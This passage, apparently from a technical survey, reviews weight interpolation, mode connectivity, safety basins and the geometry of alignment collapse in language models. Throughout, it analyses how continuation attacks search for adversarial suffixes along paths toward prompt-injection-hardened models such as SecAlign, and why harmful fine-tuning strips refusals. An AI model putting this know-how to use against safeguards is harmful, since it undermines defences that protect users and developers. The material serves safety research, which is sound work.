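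The extra step improved all twelve open models that Zheng and colleagues tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, with β between 0.1 and 0.5. They measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's response to a reference response, corrected for length. This rate rose by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points.

In a more controlled test, Zheng and colleagues trained one model on different amounts of preference data. With all the data, it won 17.3% of comparisons. With a fifth of the data, it won 12.9%, but extrapolation raised this to 21.3%. With two fifths, extrapolation added only two points, and a small extra step made the responses much longer. They suspect that this model had learned to write longer responses because the preferred responses in its training data were usually longer, and that extrapolation exaggerated this tendency. Extrapolating a safety correction could also exaggerate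 any shortcut learned in training, such as SecAlign's tendency to ignore the last instruction.

The tests by Zheng and colleagues measured helpfulness, so they don't show whether extrapolation makes a model safer. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied safety directly, mostly in small networks trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with some text, and certain combinations counted as unsafe. Safety fine-tuning taught the network to answer these with a special empty token. The researchers applied three kinds of fine-tuning and tested ten values of α from 0 to 1.5.

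For supervised fine-tuning, going past α = 1 made jailbreaks less successful with little loss on safe inputs. The same result didn't appear for DPO or for unlearning, which trains a network to make undesired responses less likely. SecAlign uses DPO, so this gives no reason to expect that increasing its correction would make the model more secure with little loss in performance. However, results from a toy network are weak evidence about a model with billions of weights.

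Adding the weight change from one fine-tuning run to another model is a form of task arithmetic, which treats differences between weights as quantities to add and subtract. Jain and colleagues added the change from unlearning to the network trained with supervised fine-tuning. Jailbreaks became less successful, and the network still handled safe inputs well. The change evidently had a similar effect from a different starting point, which fits the finding that a safety correction has an effect proportional to its size and doesn't depend on the exact path taken to reach it.

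Jain and colleagues also examined the models' activations along the line from the pre-trained Llama-2 7B to its chat version. The activations for safe and unsafe inputs moved steadily further apart as α rose, and continued to separate beyond α = 1. A gradual internal change like this could produce a sudden change in the response.

In the small networks, a higher α also made the output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. If large models behave the same way, the input landscape around a refused prompt becomes flatter as the model approaches its hardened form. A search that starts on the hardened model would then have little slope to follow, but there would still be one on an easier model. This would help explain why GCG stalls on the hardened SecAlign model. The evidence is indirect, though, because Jain and colleagues measured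 the effect of very small changes, and a suffix search replaces whole tokens.

All these results depend on the two models being closely related. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from a pre-trained model through its supervised version, the result got worse, probably because that stage of training doesn't aim at human preferences. Extrapolation also brought no improvement when developers had trained the two models separately from the same base. Zheng and colleagues suggest that quality may peak somewhere between two such models and then fall, so that continuing past the second model doesn't help. With two supervised models from different bases, extrapolation could make the model collapse completely. The researchers attribute this to a lack of mode connectivity, meaning that no path of good models joins the two.

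## Mode connectivity and barriers between weak and robust models

Mode connectivity concerns the paths in weight space between the solutions of different training runs. Each solution, or mode, is a set of weights at which training has reached a low loss. Two modes are connected if the loss stays low along some continuous path between them, and linearly connected if it stays low along the straight line. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. This evidence is relevant to continuation attacks because they also follow a path between two models, and because researchers have found a barrier between ordinary and robust classifiers that such an attack would apparently have to cross.

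### How to measure a barrier

Let θ_α be the mixture (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, and let L be the loss on a fixed set of examples. The loss barrier between θ₀ and θ₁ is

B = max over α of { L(θ_α) − [(1 − α)L(θ₀) + αL(θ₁)] }

The term in square brackets is the loss the mixture would have if the loss changed linearly between the two models. If both models have a loss of 0.2 and the worst mixture between them has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.3.

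*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses this weighted formula. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) instead subtract the plain average of the losses at the two ends. The two formulas give the same barrier when those losses are equal. But if the loss rises evenly from 0.2 to 1.0, the weighted formula gives a barrier of 0, while the plain average gives 0.4 even though the path has no hill. An undefended model and its hardened version have very different losses on injected prompts, so the weighted formula suits them better.

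Even this formula can miss a hill. If the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1, 0, 0.5, 0 and 1, the barrier is 0 because the loss never rises above its level at the ends, but there is still a hill of 0.5 between the two dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore also compute the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line.

A barrier also depends on what L measures. Along the same path, the loss can be flat on ordinary examples but have a high barrier on examples that an attacker has altered.

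### Training a curve with one free bend

In early 2018, two groups independently discovered that a curve between two trained networks can often avoid a barrier on the straight line between them. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Halfway along the line between two VGG-16 networks, the test error reached 90%, the same as random guessing. For two more modern designs, the worst errors on the line were 80% and 66%.

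They then replaced the line with a quadratic Bezier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₀ + 2t(1 − t)w + t²θ₁

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the trained networks, which stay fixed, and w is a third set of weights that pulls the curve to one side. To train the curve, the researchers pick a random t between 0 and 1, build the network φ(t), and compute its loss on some training images. They then adjust w to lower that loss, and repeat with a new t. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to w is

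2t(1 − t) · ∇L(φ(t))

The factor in front is 0.5 at t = 0.5 and 0.18 at t = 0.1, so the networks in the middle influence the bend most. As *Visualizing Mode Connectivity* points out, the whole curve lies in a two-dimensional plane, however many weights the network has.

A model with only two weights, x and y, shows why this works. Suppose its loss is (x² + y² − 1)², which is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) are both on the circle, but the straight line between them crosses the centre, where the loss is 1. A Bezier curve with its control point w at (0, 2) passes through (0, 1) instead, and its loss never exceeds 0.0625.

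On real networks, the loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the trained curves. Paths made of two straight segments joined at a bend also worked, and there were many of them. When Garipov and colleagues trained two such paths between the same pair of networks, the bends were 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of networks on the line between two solutions and moved each one downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so it could not slide back towards an end. Where the loss between neighbours was still too high, they inserted more networks. The training loss along the final paths was essentially flat, and the test error rose slightly. The solutions at the ends were different, since any two of the more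 modern networks shared at most 70% of their mistakes.

Draxler and colleagues conjecture that all weights with sufficiently low loss form a single connected region. If so, we learn little about two models by finding a low-loss path between them. A stricter test is whether the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights.

### Why a shared starting point usually removes the barrier

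One reason for barriers on the straight line is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Consider a tiny network with two hidden neurons that computes

f(x) = max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) = x

A network with two hidden ReLU neurons computes x if its input weights are 1 and −1 and its output weights are also 1 and −1. Swapping the two neurons changes both pairs to −1 and 1, and the network still computes x. But averaging the weights of the two versions makes every weight 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input, even though both versions compute the same function.

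Networks trained separately from random weights have their neurons in different orders. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), two networks are typically linearly connected only if they share the early part of training or their neurons are reordered to align them.

Frankle and colleagues measured how much training two networks must share to avoid a barrier between them. They trained an image classifier for some time, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the images in a different order. When they made the copies at the very start, the error along the path between them rose to the level of guessing for all but the smallest network. Sharing the first 1.5% of training for VGG-16, or 3% for ResNet-20, kept the barrier below two percentage points, which the researchers counted as no barrier. Two larger networks needed to share 16% and 20% of their training.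 The result was the same when the researchers gave the separated copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 the full length of training again, so the barrier had not disappeared merely because the copies had less time to drift apart.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between two models fine-tuned separately from the same pre-trained weights. The pre-trained network had learned to classify photographs, and the new tasks included chest X-rays, clip art and quick sketches. Two models trained from scratch on one of these tasks did have a barrier between them, even when they started from the same random weights.

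Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that pre-training leads into a flat basin of the loss landscape and that fine-tuning stays there. This would explain the missing barrier, because in a convex basin the loss along a straight line between two models never exceeds the linear interpolation of their losses. The distances between the models partly support this account. On clip art, two fine-tuned models were 178 apart in weight space, compared with 822 for two models trained from scratch. On X-rays, however, the distances were 200 and 255, so closeness alone can't be the reason.

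Safety fine-tuning starts from the undefended language model, so the hardened version begins with its neurons in the same order. Methods such as LoRA also change only some of the weights. The barrier between the two models is therefore probably low, though this is not guaranteed.

### Fine-tuned models with a barrier between them

Juneja and colleagues found exceptions among models that started from the same pre-trained weights. They studied copies of BERT, an early language model, trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same training data and differed only in the order of that data and in the random starting weights of the final layer. They scored similarly on ordinary test sentences, but some relied on a shortcut and labeled any second sentence made of words from the first as following from it. For example, these models labeled "the cat scared the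 dog" as following from "the dog scared the cat".

The researchers compared the five copies that relied on this shortcut most with the five that relied on it least. Straight lines between copies in the same group had no barrier, but lines from one group to the other did, even in the loss on ordinary sentences, where the shortcut did little harm. The researchers found similar clusters among models trained to recognise duplicate questions. Models near the edge of a cluster sometimes moved to the other one during training, while those near the centre settled more firmly in their own.

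Two safety-tuned models could differ in the same way. There might be a barrier between a SecAlign model that ignores the last instruction and one that distinguishes instructions from data in some other way. But the BERT models were fine-tuned from the same weights and compared with each other, so the experiment doesn't show a barrier between a model and the weights it started from.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, compared fine-tuned models with their starting points. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 images containing a small box whose position indicated the correct class, and the classifiers learned to rely on it. They then fine-tuned these classifiers on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned model usually remained linearly connected to the original and continued to rely on the box. With a large learning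 rate, a barrier appeared between the two models, and the fine-tuned model stopped relying on the box.

In one test, 60% of the original training images had a box. After fine-tuning with a medium learning rate, the model classified 75.7% of images without boxes correctly, but only 23.6% when a box was in a random position. When the researchers replaced the picture and left the box in place, the model gave the answer indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. They then fine-tuned with two extra loss terms. One forced a barrier between the new and old models, and the other made the model's internal responses similar with and without the box. Accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73.4%. When the picture was replaced, the model gave the box's answer 8.75% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

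Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if there is a loss barrier on the straight line between two models' weights, even after reordering neurons to match, the models use different features of the input. The absence of a barrier does not show that they use the same features. They note that simple linear models can be interpolated without a barrier even if they work in different ways. If the loss stays flat between a model and its safety-tuned version, fine-tuning may have left the underlying mechanism unchanged, but this does not prove it.

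### Results on recent language models

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees with the work on image classifiers. It says models fine-tuned from one pre-trained checkpoint are considerably better connected along straight lines than independently trained ones, because fine-tuning usually makes small changes that stay in the same basin. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses the same theory to argue that interpolating between a model that answers directly and one that reasons at length should produce models that behave well.

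Aligning the neurons may not be enough to remove the barrier between independently trained language models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that the transformers behind current language models have further symmetries. For example, an attention layer multiplies its query and key matrices together, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the result unchanged. Accounting for such symmetries can reduce or remove the barrier. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that making networks wider also steadily improved the mixtures, until they matched the original models without any reordering of neurons.

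In narrow networks, the training algorithm can also create a barrier. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) constructs a case in which the solutions with zero loss form separate regions, and different algorithms end up in different regions. The paper's experiments used GPT-2 models with about 30 and 50 million weights.

These findings mostly concern models less closely related than a language model and its hardened version. The measurements on Meta-SecAlign at partial strength are more relevant. They show no sign of a barrier in average ability or in resistance to fixed injections, though searching for the best attack on each mixture could reveal one.

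### A barrier in robustness

In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) searched for the best attack on each model along a path. They used regular image classifiers, which had learned from ordinary images, and robust ones, which had learned from images that an attack had altered during training to cause mistakes.

The researchers connected pairs of VGG classifiers for CIFAR-10 with Bezier curves and trained each curve on ordinary images. They then attacked nine evenly spaced models on each curve, using every test image. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255 and used the gradient to adjust its changes ten times. The robustness loss is a model's loss on these altered images against the correct labels, so a higher value means a more vulnerable model.

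The standard loss, measured on unaltered images, had no barrier between any pair of models, but the robustness loss had one between every pair. This barrier was higher when at least one of the models was robust. Even when both endpoints were robust, the models on the curve between them were more vulnerable than either endpoint. Training the path preserved accuracy on unaltered images, which was its only objective.

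Zhao and colleagues then trained new curves on attacked images. At each step they chose a random model on the curve, searched for the image changes that fooled it most, and adjusted the curve's bend to lower the loss on the changed images. The table shows where the robustness loss had a barrier.

| Models at the ends | Curve trained on ordinary images | Curve trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
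| Two regular | Barrier | No barrier |
| One regular, one robust | Higher barrier | Barrier |
| Two robust | Higher barrier | No barrier |

They conclude that there is always a barrier between a regular and a robust model, and see this as geometric evidence that robustness involves a trade-off. This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because every curve had a single bend and the training minimised the average loss along the curve rather than the highest loss. A more flexible path might avoid the barrier.

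The height of the robustness loss closely followed another quantity, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. The input Hessian describes how the loss curves as the image changes and the weights stay fixed. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply. If the gradient g with respect to the image points in that direction, an attack of size ε raises the loss to about

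loss under attack ≈ loss on the original image + ε · ‖g‖ + (ε²/2) · λ

Zhao and colleagues argue that the first two terms hardly change along the path, so differences in robustness must come from λ. They assume that the standard loss is constant along the path and infer that the size of its gradient is constant too. This follows only if the loss is constant on every image near the original, including the attacked images, but then the robustness loss would also be constant and there could be no barrier. If the loss is constant only on the original image, the gradient term can change. The evidence for the link to λ is therefore mainly the measured correlation, which the researchers also found on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

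The result is hard to apply to suffixes because curvature, like the gradient, poorly predicts the effect of replacing a whole token. The experiment does show that moving through weight space can reshape the input landscape without changing performance on ordinary inputs.

Models along a curve can also be safer than the two models it connects. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues connected two classifiers with a backdoor that made them choose a particular class whenever a small white block appeared in the corner of an image. The backdoor worked at least 98% of the time in both. They trained the curve on 2,500 clean images, and a model one tenth of the way along it reached 88% accuracy while the backdoor's success rate fell to 1.1%. Fine-tuning one of the original models on the same images gave 84% accuracy and a backdoor success rate of 1.5%, so most of the improvement seems to have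 come from the clean images rather than the shape of the path.

### Paths that stay robust

Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, connected two image classifiers, one trained to resist attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel and the other to resist attacks with a limit on the total change to the image. Models along an ordinary Bezier curve between them lost robustness to both kinds of attack.

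When the researchers trained the curve on both kinds of attack, it contained models that resisted both. The best one classified 48.19% of images correctly under whichever attack lowered its accuracy more. An earlier method, which trained a single model on both attacks, reached 45.92%. A classifier trained only against the per-pixel attack scored 49.03% under that attack but 29.66% under the other.

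The improvement over the earlier method is modest, and the comparison favoured the curve, which took 350 rounds of training in total (150 for each end and another 50 for the curve itself), while the single model had 200. Choosing the best of many models on a curve also raises the score somewhat. More importantly, robust models existed between the two ends, but the researchers found them only when they trained for robustness. An ordinary low-loss path is therefore poor evidence about how vulnerable the models on it are.

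### Why the barrier need not stop a continuation attack

A higher robustness loss means that a model is easier to attack. A barrier in that loss between a regular and a robust model therefore means that the models between them are easier to attack than one would expect from the two endpoints. This is consistent with the success of continuation attacks in moving from undefended language models to hardened ones.

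Suppose the lowest attack loss any suffix can reach is 0.1 on the undefended model and 0.5 on the hardened one. If this loss rose evenly along the path between them, it would be 0.3 halfway. With a barrier in the defender's loss, it might be only 0.1 there. The attack would then be no harder in the first half than at the start, but the lowest attack loss would rise by 0.4 in the second half instead of 0.2, so the attacker may need smaller steps near the hardened model.

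Zhao and colleagues also attacked each model on the curve separately. This measured how vulnerable each one was, but a continuation attack depends on whether an input that works on one model is close to an input that works on the next. One of their smaller tests addresses this more directly. They created altered images that fooled a classifier at one end of a curve 85% of the time, then tried them on the averaged output of randomly chosen models along the curve. The success rate fell only to 79%, so many of the images evidently worked on other models without adjustment, although both ends of this curve were regular classifiers.

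A continuation attack on suffixes succeeds if there is a chain of models θ₀, θ₁, …, θₖ and suffixes s₀, s₁, …, sₖ in which each suffix works on its own model and the search can get from each suffix to the next. Mode connectivity doesn't guarantee such a chain. Suppose only two suffixes, A and B, work anywhere on the path, and they have no tokens in common. As α goes from 0 to 1, the attack loss of A rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 and that of B falls evenly from 0.9 to 0.1. All other suffixes have a loss of 2 throughout. With a threshold of 0.5, A works on the first half of the path and B on the second, so every model has a working suffix. The developer's training examples contain neither suffix, and the training loss is 0.2 along the whole path, so there is no barrier. But a search that starts from A and replaces one token at a time can't reach B, because every string in between has a loss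 of 2. The attack ends with A, which has a loss of 0.9 on the hardened model, although B would have worked.

A chain can also exist without mode connectivity. Suppose the mixture in the middle prints the attacker's target word in response to almost everything, which raises the loss on ordinary examples from 0.2 at both ends to 3, a barrier of 2.8. A suffix with an attack loss of 0.1 on the weakened model, nearly 0 in the middle and 0.4 on the hardened model still works all the way along the line, so the attacker doesn't have to change any tokens.

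The successful attack through 51 mixtures of Llama-3 and SecAlign shows that the search could get from one model to the other on most of the prompts, but not that the line between them is free of barriers.

Some barriers would hinder an attacker. If the mixtures in the middle produced only nonsense, there might be no suffix that worked on them, and the search would get little guidance. A developer might consider forcing a barrier between the undefended and the hardened model, as Lubana and colleagues did for their classifiers. This could spoil the mixtures, and if the model also came to rely on different features, it might become more robust. But the barrier would block only the straight path between the two models. An auditor could still follow the real checkpoints around it, and functional homotopy builds its own chain of checkpoints.

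## The region in weight space where a model stays safe

Researchers have studied the weight space around a single safety-tuned model by moving its weights in various directions and checking whether it still refuses harmful requests. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced plots of the results, which they call safety landscapes. They found that open chat models sit in a safety basin, a region where random changes to the weights leave the model about as safe as before. Even a wide basin may not stop someone from weakening a model through training, because training doesn't move the weights at random and the edge of the basin is very close in some directions.

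### How to draw a safety landscape

To draw a landscape along one direction d, move the weights θ along it in steps and measure the ASR at each step:

f(α) = ASR(θ + α · d)

A second direction turns the curve into a surface, f(α, β) = ASR(θ + α · d₁ + β · d₂). Peng and colleagues used 20 steps on each axis, so each surface required about 400 altered models. They gave each model 80 harmful requests without adversarial suffixes and counted a response as a successful attack if it contained no stock refusal phrase. The ASR here is therefore the share of these requests that the model doesn't refuse.

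For a random direction, a program draws every entry of d from a bell curve. Some layers have much larger weights than others, and noise that ruins one layer may hardly affect another. Peng and colleagues therefore rescaled the part of the direction that belongs to each layer i to the length of that layer's own weights:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

At α = 0.1, the weights in every layer then change by 10% of their norm. The direction can also point towards another model, so that the landscape shows the line between the two models, as in weight interpolation.

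### A flat floor and steep walls

Peng and colleagues drew random landscapes for chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. Close to each original model, the ASR stayed low and nearly constant, but beyond a certain distance it rose almost in a single step. These basins of low ASR differed in depth and width, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a wider one than the 7-billion-parameter version. The shape was similar when another language model judged the responses and when the team used a different set of harmful requests.

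The flat floor was unexpected because fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can remove a model's refusals, which had suggested that aligned models sit at a sharp point in weight space.

At the far ends of these plots, a high ASR is weak evidence that the model complied with harmful requests. At α = −0.5 and 0.5, the altered Llama 2 produced nonsense, which the phrase test counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. At α = −0.25, the model still solved an arithmetic problem correctly but complied with a harmful request. At α = 0.25, it refused the request but gave a confused answer to the arithmetic problem. The test also produced false refusals, because the untuned Llama 2 sometimes repeated its safety instructions and this was counted as refusing.

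Peng and colleagues also tested Llama 2 on algebra, history and foreign policy. These scores changed gradually, and the algebra score was highest at α = 0.2 instead of at the model's original weights. The researchers concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to how Peng and colleagues measured ability. Tests based on the probability of the right answer give a smooth curve. When Chen, Wei and colleagues instead had models write out answers and marked each one right or wrong, general knowledge, mathematics and coding had basins too. Greedy decoding would be expected to produce this result, but they argue that it isn't the full explanation, because the wording of the answers often changed inside a basin while the answers remained correct. Either way, the contrast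 between safety and ability seems to come mostly from the choice of test.

### VISAGE, a score for the basin

Peng and colleagues summarise a landscape in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of [100 − ASR(α)], over points where ASR(α) is below 100

The values of α are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The final score is the mean over three random directions. Llama-2-7B scored 85.3, and Llama-3-8B, given Llama 2's safety instructions, scored 90.4.

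The condition on the right makes the score harder to interpret, because a model with a much narrower basin can score higher. If the ASR at five evenly spaced points is 20, 0, 0, 0 and 20, the score is 92. If the ASR is 100, 100, 0, 100 and 100, only the middle point counts, so the score is 100. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in later work.

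The score also depends on the instructions that come before the user's request. An early version of Mistral-7B scored 74.1 with its default instructions and 20.8 without any, although its weights were the same. A safety basin therefore depends on the particular set of prompts as well as the weights.

Peng and colleagues propose the VISAGE score to predict how well a model will withstand fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Vicuna, and they give Vicuna's score as 73.3 in one place and 77.4 in another. After training on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. After a hundred, it was 95.4% for Llama 2 and 96.7% for Vicuna. Llama 2, which had the higher score, did slightly better each time, but a comparison of two models can't establish that the score predicts how well a model withstands fine-tuning.

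Plotted on the landscape, the weights saved during this training moved steadily away from the original model and out of the basin. When the training data contained equal numbers of harmful and safe examples, the weights stayed inside it and the ASR remained close to zero.

### What a formal basin guarantees

Chen, Wei and colleagues give a definition that allows proofs. Let S(θ) be a model's score on some test, from 0 to 1. For safety, it is the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely. Let ε be random noise that changes each weight independently, with standard deviation σ. The model has a σ-basin if the noise lowers its average score by no more than a small amount τ:

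S(θ) − E[S(θ + ε)] ≤ τ

Qwen2.5-7B's average safety score is estimated to stay at 0.9 or above at a noise level of σ = 0.003. An appendix gives this value as σ = 0.03, but the smaller value fits the other measurements better, since the model's coding score had already dropped to zero at σ = 0.006.

The proof uses randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers developed to certify image classifiers against altered inputs. Suppose that the noisy model's average score is p and that fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance r. Its new average score is at least

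Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The idea is that the noise forms a cloud of possible models around the original weights. A short move shifts the cloud only slightly, so most of it overlaps with the old one and the average score can't change much.

The bound holds for fine-tuning in any direction, but it weakens quickly as the weights move further. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, it guarantees a score of 0.61 after a move of 0.003 and 0.50 after a move of 0.0038. At 0.01, which Chen, Wei and colleagues list as the radius of the guaranteed region, the bound is only 0.02. The guarantee also applies only to the noisy model, so a developer would have to add noise to the weights in use.

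The noise itself covers a far greater distance. A random change of about 0.003 in each of 7 billion weights has a total length of

0.003 · √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions moved the weights by 3.14 in one run and 0.25 in another. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved them by 0.071. All three distances are larger than the guarantee covers but far smaller than 251.

Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays within the basin, but a short distance from the hardened model is no evidence that another model is safe. The same measurements put the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B only 26 away from its untuned base model, so all of its later training, including whatever made it safe, fits into about a tenth of the basin's radius.

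The direction matters much more. When Chen, Wei and colleagues used gradients to search for the most damaging direction, every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. The effects of real fine-tuning fell between those of this worst direction and those of random noise. The direction towards an official long-context version of the model behaved much like a random one. Training on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, gave a narrower basin. Training on harmful data quickly destroyed safety but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact.

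They also tried to widen the basin by adding noise to the weights during pre-training. In a small GPT-2 model, this reduced the damage that later fine-tuning did to the model's predictions of ordinary text, but the experiment didn't test safety.

### Why random directions are mostly harmless

A basin can be wide in random directions and narrow in chosen ones because weight space has so many dimensions. Suppose that safety is sensitive to changes in only d of the n dimensions. Take a random direction of length 1. Its squared coordinates add up to 1 and no dimension is special, so each squared coordinate is 1/n on average. The d sensitive dimensions together contain an average share of

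d / n

of the squared length. With d = 1,000 and n = 8 billion, this is 1 part in 8 million.

The fraction of the step's length in the sensitive dimensions is the square root of that, about 1 part in 2,800. So a random step has to be about 2,800 times as long as a step aimed at those dimensions to move the model equally far within them. The 1,000 is only an illustration, but the ratio stays large for any d that is small compared with n.

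Landscapes plotted along random directions therefore measure a model's resistance to accidental noise, such as rounding errors in the weights. They give little information about its resistance to training, because training follows a gradient. Functional homotopy also follows a gradient when it weakens a model.

### The directions that AsFT allows

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the width of the basin depends on direction. They defined the alignment direction as the weights of a chat model minus those of its untuned base, and compared it with the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful data moves the weights. The table shows how far the weights could move in each direction, on a relative scale, before the model's safety crossed a fixed threshold.

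| Direction | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |

The models stayed safe when moved between 13 and 67 times as far in the alignment direction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this shape a narrow safety basin. Moving far enough backwards along the alignment direction is still unsafe, because it leads to the untuned model.

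The proposed explanation is that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. The cosine of the angle between the two averaged 0.0006, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. But random directions are also nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine of about 0.0085, and random moves are mostly harmless, so being perpendicular can't by itself make an update dangerous.

The AsFT method adds a penalty to the loss during fine-tuning:

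total loss = task loss + c · ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

Here ΔW is the change to the weights, C is a matrix that keeps only the part of that change in the alignment direction, and I is the identity matrix, so (I − C)ΔW is the rest of the change. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, and values between 0.1 and 10 worked about equally well.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on four models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 news-classification examples, a tenth of them harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave unsafe responses to an average of 43.1% of harmful requests. AsFT reduced that average to 7.6%, and accuracy on the task fell only from 88.3% to 87.8%.

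It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the alignment direction. If that direction covers only a small part of weight space, penalising changes everywhere else is close to penalising the whole update, which keeps the model near its starting point. The researchers also tried penalising changes in the alignment direction instead, and this did not improve safety. But that penalty leaves most of weight space free, so one would expect it to fail anyway. A comparison with a penalty on the whole update would show how much the alignment direction contributes.

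### Fisher information

To say how sensitive a model is in each direction, researchers use the Fisher information matrix:

F(θ) = E[ ∇log Pθ(y | x) · ∇log Pθ(y | x)ᵀ ]

The gradients are over the weights. The average runs over prompts x and over the responses y that the model itself would give, each weighted by its probability. For a small change Δ in the weights, the matrix gives the KL divergence between the old and new predictions:

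KL(Pθ ‖ Pθ₊Δ) ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F(θ) Δ

Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the divergence in that direction. Moving a distance δ along it produces a divergence of about ½λδ², so the divergence rises steeply when λ is large and stays nearly flat when λ is small.

A model with a single weight w shows how this works. Suppose that it refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and otherwise complies. The derivative of the log probability with respect to w is 1 − p for refusing and −p for complying, so

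F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the Fisher information is 0.25. At p = 0.99 it is only 0.0099, because a small change in w hardly affects a model that is almost certain to refuse.

### The fourth-power law

Training on harmless data often damages safety. This is surprising if safety depends on few directions, because fine-tuning on an unrelated task should then almost always miss them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose that fine-tuning can start in a harmless direction and then curve into a sensitive one. Their argument requires three conditions.

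The first, low-rank sensitivity, is that nearly all the curvature of the Fisher matrix lies in a few directions. The second, initial orthogonality, is that the gradient of the new task is at first almost perpendicular to these directions. The third, curvature coupling, is that the gradient turns towards them as the weights move. A constant γ measures how strongly it turns, with more sensitive directions counting for more.

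Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss and ∇g its matrix of second derivatives, both at the starting weights θ*. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t · g + (t²/2) · ∇g · g

The first term is the initial direction, which barely touches the sensitive part of weight space. The second comes from the turning of the gradient, and within the sensitive part it grows as γt²/2. The loss of safety is quadratic in this drift, which gives a lower bound of about

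½ · (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time therefore makes the lower bound sixteen times as large.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Let x serve the new task and let z control safety, with a safety loss of 4z². The task's loss is −x − xz, and training starts at x = 0 and z = 0. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so at first only x changes, and someone who checked only the first step would see no danger. But once x is positive, increasing z also lowers the task's loss. After a short training time t, x grows to about t and z to about t²/2, so the safety loss is about t⁴, which is 0.0001 at t = 0.1, 0.0016 at t = 0.2 and 0.026 at t = 0.4.

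This mechanism is plausible, but the proof rests on strong assumptions. Springer and colleagues assume that the starting model already behaves exactly as its developers want, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition. They also treat training as continuous plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient. If the initial gradient isn't exactly perpendicular, the bound only becomes useful once the curved part of the motion outgrows the small straight part.

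The proof as written also has a gap. The quadratic formula for the safety loss is an approximation, and its error can grow as the cube of the total distance moved. Most of that distance comes from the harmless motion, which is proportional to t, so the error can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The proof must also show that moving in insensitive directions causes a much smaller error. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic.

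The experiments test only parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe responses to estimate the Fisher matrices of separate blocks of weights, and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. This supports low-rank sensitivity, although a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues, however many dimensions matter.

They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from each weight change Δ. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from those that didn't. The exception was a set of ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected because it damages safety. With LoRA, the score didn't track the damage clearly.

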